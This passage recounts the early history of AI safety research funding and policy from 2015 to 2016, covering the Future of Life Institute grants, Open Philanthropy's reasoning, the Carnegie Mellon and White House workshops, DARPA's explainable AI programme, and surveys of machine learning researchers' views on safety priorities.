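After the conference, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied in the first round, and 37 received grants. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* puts the total awarded at about $7 million, while its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million. Over a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI strategy and policy under Bostrom. Other grants paid for work on autonomous weapons, the economics of automation, and a code of ethics for researchers.

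A few of the projects dealt with the problems that had bothered Amodei. The closest match is Fuxin Li's proposal, which used nearly the same reasoning a year before Amodei's talk at Carnegie Mellon. Li wrote that very little was understood about deep networks and that their error rates rose greatly when images were changed in ways people couldn't notice. He planned to estimate how far a new image lay from the region in which a network works well, so that a robot could avoid dangerous manoeuvres based on a bad prediction.

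Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 (Kumar, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, 2016). He complained that existing methods were designed for one set of test conditions, and that most systems could not detect when their assumptions no longer held. A self-driving car that did well in most conditions might perform arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster and keep driving. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main association of AI researchers, received $200,000 (Kumar, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, 2016). He wanted systems to cope with "unknown unknowns", things their designers had not anticipated. His systems would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the most useful of the rest. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon proposed robots that explain their actions when people ask.

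Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, provided part of the money. It added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and explained its reasons in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It was broadly concerned that systems that might match people at most mental tasks within the century could cause a catastrophe. It thought, with low confidence, that the most promising research directions included transparency, robustness to changes of context, and programs that accurately estimate their own uncertainty. On transparency, it argued that people might become unable to follow the internal processes of more capable systems, and that research aimed at capabilities would not necessarily fix this.

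By May 2015, Amodei was one of the advisers reading the applications. This was before the Google Photos mislabelling incident, which fits his account that the incident only reinforced a worry he already had. He also had some influence on the result. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records that he argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants.

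Deep learning was nevertheless under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were part of the reason, since the organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student.

By April 2017 the grant-holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy was fairly satisfied but had become more worried about researchers calling work they would have done anyway "safety research".

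### Two statements from researchers, and a workshop in New York

In October 2015, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's main research laboratory, published a more general view of the risks in *Rise of Concerns about AI*. They doubted that a machine could redesign itself into a superintelligence, because they thought this ran counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms for learning and reasoning. They still wanted somebody to study the possibility, but urged their colleagues to concentrate on nearer risks.

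Dietterich and Horvitz listed five risks from AI: bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine takes too literally, confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, and effects on jobs and incomes. They discussed learned systems under bugs, and said it was a challenge to guarantee that such systems behave properly. They saw another challenge in making any AI system behave well in situations nobody foresaw. They suggested having a second process watch the system and raise an alarm. They didn't mention neural networks or the difficulty of understanding one.

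Their most prescient warning was about shared control. Seven months before the crash at Williston, they wrote that a person who has not been paying close attention will lack a detailed understanding of the situation and may make poor decisions on taking over.

Steinhardt had published an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, earlier in 2015. He hoped other researchers would set out their views on the risks, now that entrepreneurs, philosophers and a $10 million fund had taken a position. He separated problems that call for "ordinary engineering" from those that call for "extraordinary engineering", then looked for research that could start now and still serve the long-term goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed the same plan a year later.

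In June 2016, the same week that the agenda came out, Steinhardt and others ran a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York. The organisers asked when people can trust a system that has done well in the past to keep doing so, which is the problem of distributional shift. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the workshop through the 2015 grants and judged that it had been good for the field. The workshop brought machine learning researchers together at their own conference, and it focused on reliability much more than on superintelligence.

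### The White House comes to Carnegie Mellon

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted four public workshops on AI in 2016. The one on safety took place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, after a day of technical talks on the 27th.

The organisers of a 2016 workshop at Carnegie Mellon University argued for it mostly on the grounds of adoption. *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a belief among technical leaders that confidence in AI's safety was now the main limit on its use, and gives the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organisers thought safety was hard to assure because the systems and their surroundings were complicated, and harder still when systems kept changing as they learned. The university's press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence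 Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016), opens by saying that AI will help people only to the extent that they trust it. Explanation received less attention, though an announcement by CPS-VO (2016), a network for engineers of computer-controlled machinery, listed learning models "with explanatory capabilities" among the first day's topics.

The speakers on 27 June included Horvitz, Amodei, and Andrew Moore, the dean of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. Dietterich and Veloso spoke the next day, as did the heads of two research offices for the military and the intelligence agencies, a cybersecurity official from the National Security Council, and engineers from Uber and a car-parts maker. Most of the talks concerned "safety-critical" systems, whose failure could injure people, and speakers repeatedly mentioned cars and hospitals.

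One attendee, who was interested in the long-term control of AI, took detailed notes that describe a shared motive missing from the official announcements. Moore argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that a few accidents might frighten the public into freezing research, perhaps within one or two years. Andrew Grotto, the National Security Council official, compared AI with genetically modified crops, which European consumers had rejected despite what he saw as large benefits. The attendee summed up the general intention as preventing accidents so that the field would not lose its funding, but added that the speakers also cared about safety for its own sake.

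The notes are one person's selection, but fear of a public backlash was a natural motive for people who depended on public money. Oddly, someone driven mainly by that fear should worry most about accidents that make headlines.

The fear proved wrong, or at least exaggerated. News of the Williston crash broke two days after the workshop closed, but neither that death nor later ones led to a freeze on research.

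Superintelligence got a cool reception. When Horvitz raised it as the elephant in the room, one attendee noticed amusement in the audience. Conn, who watched all four White House events, was struck by how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Baum (2016), who studies catastrophic risks, wrote in October 2016 that many people in AI had reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it a distraction from real, current problems.

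Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research office, told the workshop that AI systems needed verification, validation, security and control, almost the same list that Russell and his co-authors had drawn up. He also asked for "auditability", a weaker requirement than a full explanation. John Launchbury of DARPA, the American military's research agency, said that explanation was harder to get from an AI system than description or prediction.

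### DARPA pays for explanations

In August 2016, DARPA invited proposals for Explainable Artificial Intelligence, the first large public programme motivated by the opacity of machine learning. DARPA believed that the most accurate learning methods, especially deep networks, tended to be the hardest to explain. It wanted methods that stayed accurate and also produced explanations, so that an intelligence analyst or a soldier working with an autonomous vehicle would know when to rely on the machine.

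RoboticsTomorrow's *Research aims to make artificial intelligence explain itself* (2017) reports that eight professors at Oregon State received $6.5 million to make systems such as self-driving vehicles and robots more trustworthy. That is about as much as the Future of Life Institute gave all 37 of its grant winners the year before.

DARPA's reason was different from Amodei's. It wanted users to trust the system the right amount, and an explanation can produce trust without being true, as later tests of saliency maps showed. Open Philanthropy thought interest aroused by the 2015 grants might have contributed to the programme, but had no specific evidence of this. It had better evidence of a link between the open letter and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then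 argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

### What the White House concluded

In October 2016 the White House published a plan for federal research and a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report accepted that experts saw inherent difficulties in understanding and predicting advanced AI systems. It described the main safety challenge as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the open world, where unpredictable things happen. It also discussed the problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had appeared less than four months earlier.

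One of the research plan's seven strategies is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. Under that heading, the planners wrote that many algorithms, including those based on deep learning, were opaque to their users. They considered this especially troublesome in fields such as medicine, where doctors need reasons for a diagnosis. They also asked for research on trust, verification, defence against attacks, and the long-term problem of giving systems the right goals.

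MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints the White House report's passage on superintelligence. The committee behind the report agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those worries were justified. It said the government should address present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research.

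This is an official version of Amodei's answer to Ng, and it depends on the same assumption that lessons will carry over. It also depends on having enough time, and given what AI agents can already do, "at least decades" now looks like a poor basis for planning.

The public comments the White House had invited show how much people still disagreed about opacity. Those described here come from MIRI's selection of comments that dealt with safety, so they are not a fair sample. X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed all five problems in the June agenda as the right ones for companies to keep in mind. The association of AI researchers that Dietterich led asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and for limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up. The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, wrote that AI "is not a mechanical mystery"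 but a technology designed by people.

### How much weight opacity carried

The table shows the reasons each group gave. "Unexpected behaviour" covers any concern about systems failing in ways or places their designers did not foresee.

| Document | Opacity | Unexpected behaviour | Security | Trust | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | no | no | in passing | no | no |
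| Russell and colleagues, research priorities | no | yes | yes | in passing | yes |
| Open Philanthropy, August 2015 | yes | yes | no | no | human-level AI |
| Dietterich and Horvitz, October 2015 | no | yes | yes | no | yes, as unlikely |
| Carnegie Mellon announcements, June 2016 | in passing | yes | in passing | yes | no |
| DARPA's programme, August 2016 | yes | in passing | no | yes | no |
| White House report and plan, October 2016 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, as remote |

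Nearly everyone was concerned about unexpected behaviour. Fewer were concerned about opacity, and DARPA and the White House planners tied it to whether users could trust a system, not to the risk of unforeseeable accidents. Open Philanthropy, which Amodei was advising, came closest to his version of the argument.

The speech and image failures may not have persuaded these institutions. The open letter came out of a conference where superintelligence was a major subject, and the White House had self-driving cars and public opinion to consider. The failures probably mattered more to individual researchers such as Li, Liang and Amodei.

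### What machine learning researchers thought

A survey is a better guide to the views of the wider field than signatures and speeches, which come from people who choose to speak up. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, who had one of the 2015 grants, and her colleagues sent a survey to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of these, 352 (21%) replied.

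Grace and her co-authors report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12% wanted less. The survey ended a week after the June agenda appeared, so the agenda can't have had much effect on the answers.

The usual margin of error on 48% would be about five percentage points, but the researchers who didn't reply are a far bigger source of doubt. If all 352 respondents answered this question, about 169 of them wanted more priority for safety research. The true share among all 1,634 researchers would then be 10% if none of the other 1,282 agreed with them, and 89% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who care about safety may well be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI.

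The question was also broad. Its examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, long-term existential risk and policy, so a respondent who wanted more of any one of these could answer "more". A narrower question presented a short argument by Russell about the danger of highly capable systems with the wrong goals. Of those who answered, 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI. A discussion of the results on the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that how soon people expect powerful AI and how dangerous they expect it to be are separate questions. Many respondents apparently thought the problem was real but not yet urgent.

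Grace and others repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals. About 70% of the 2,778 respondents, who were 15% of those invited, wanted safety research to have more priority. The two surveys sampled different groups, so part of the rise from 48% may reflect who was asked. But both asked about priority relative to the present, and safety research had grown a great deal in between, so the 2023 respondents wanted an increase from a higher level.

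### Counting the research

In 2015 the largest programme devoted to AI safety was the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, which came to a little over $2 million a year. That was equal to about 0.2% of US federal spending on unclassified AI research that year, which the White House put at about $1.1 billion. The comparison is rough, because the grants included some for economics and law, and agencies also paid for safety work under other names, such as the verification of aircraft software.

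The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of the AI articles published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, and that the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that time. This 2% and the earlier percentage measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a tenfold rise.

The 2% figure also depends heavily on what counts as safety research. A paper on invisible changes to photographs may count even if the researcher only wanted a better benchmark score. The relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy would make the figure too high, while leaving out companies' unpublished work on their own models would make it too low. Hendrycks and colleagues evidently did not consider the matter settled in 2021, since they opened their agenda by stating that safety should be a leading research priority.
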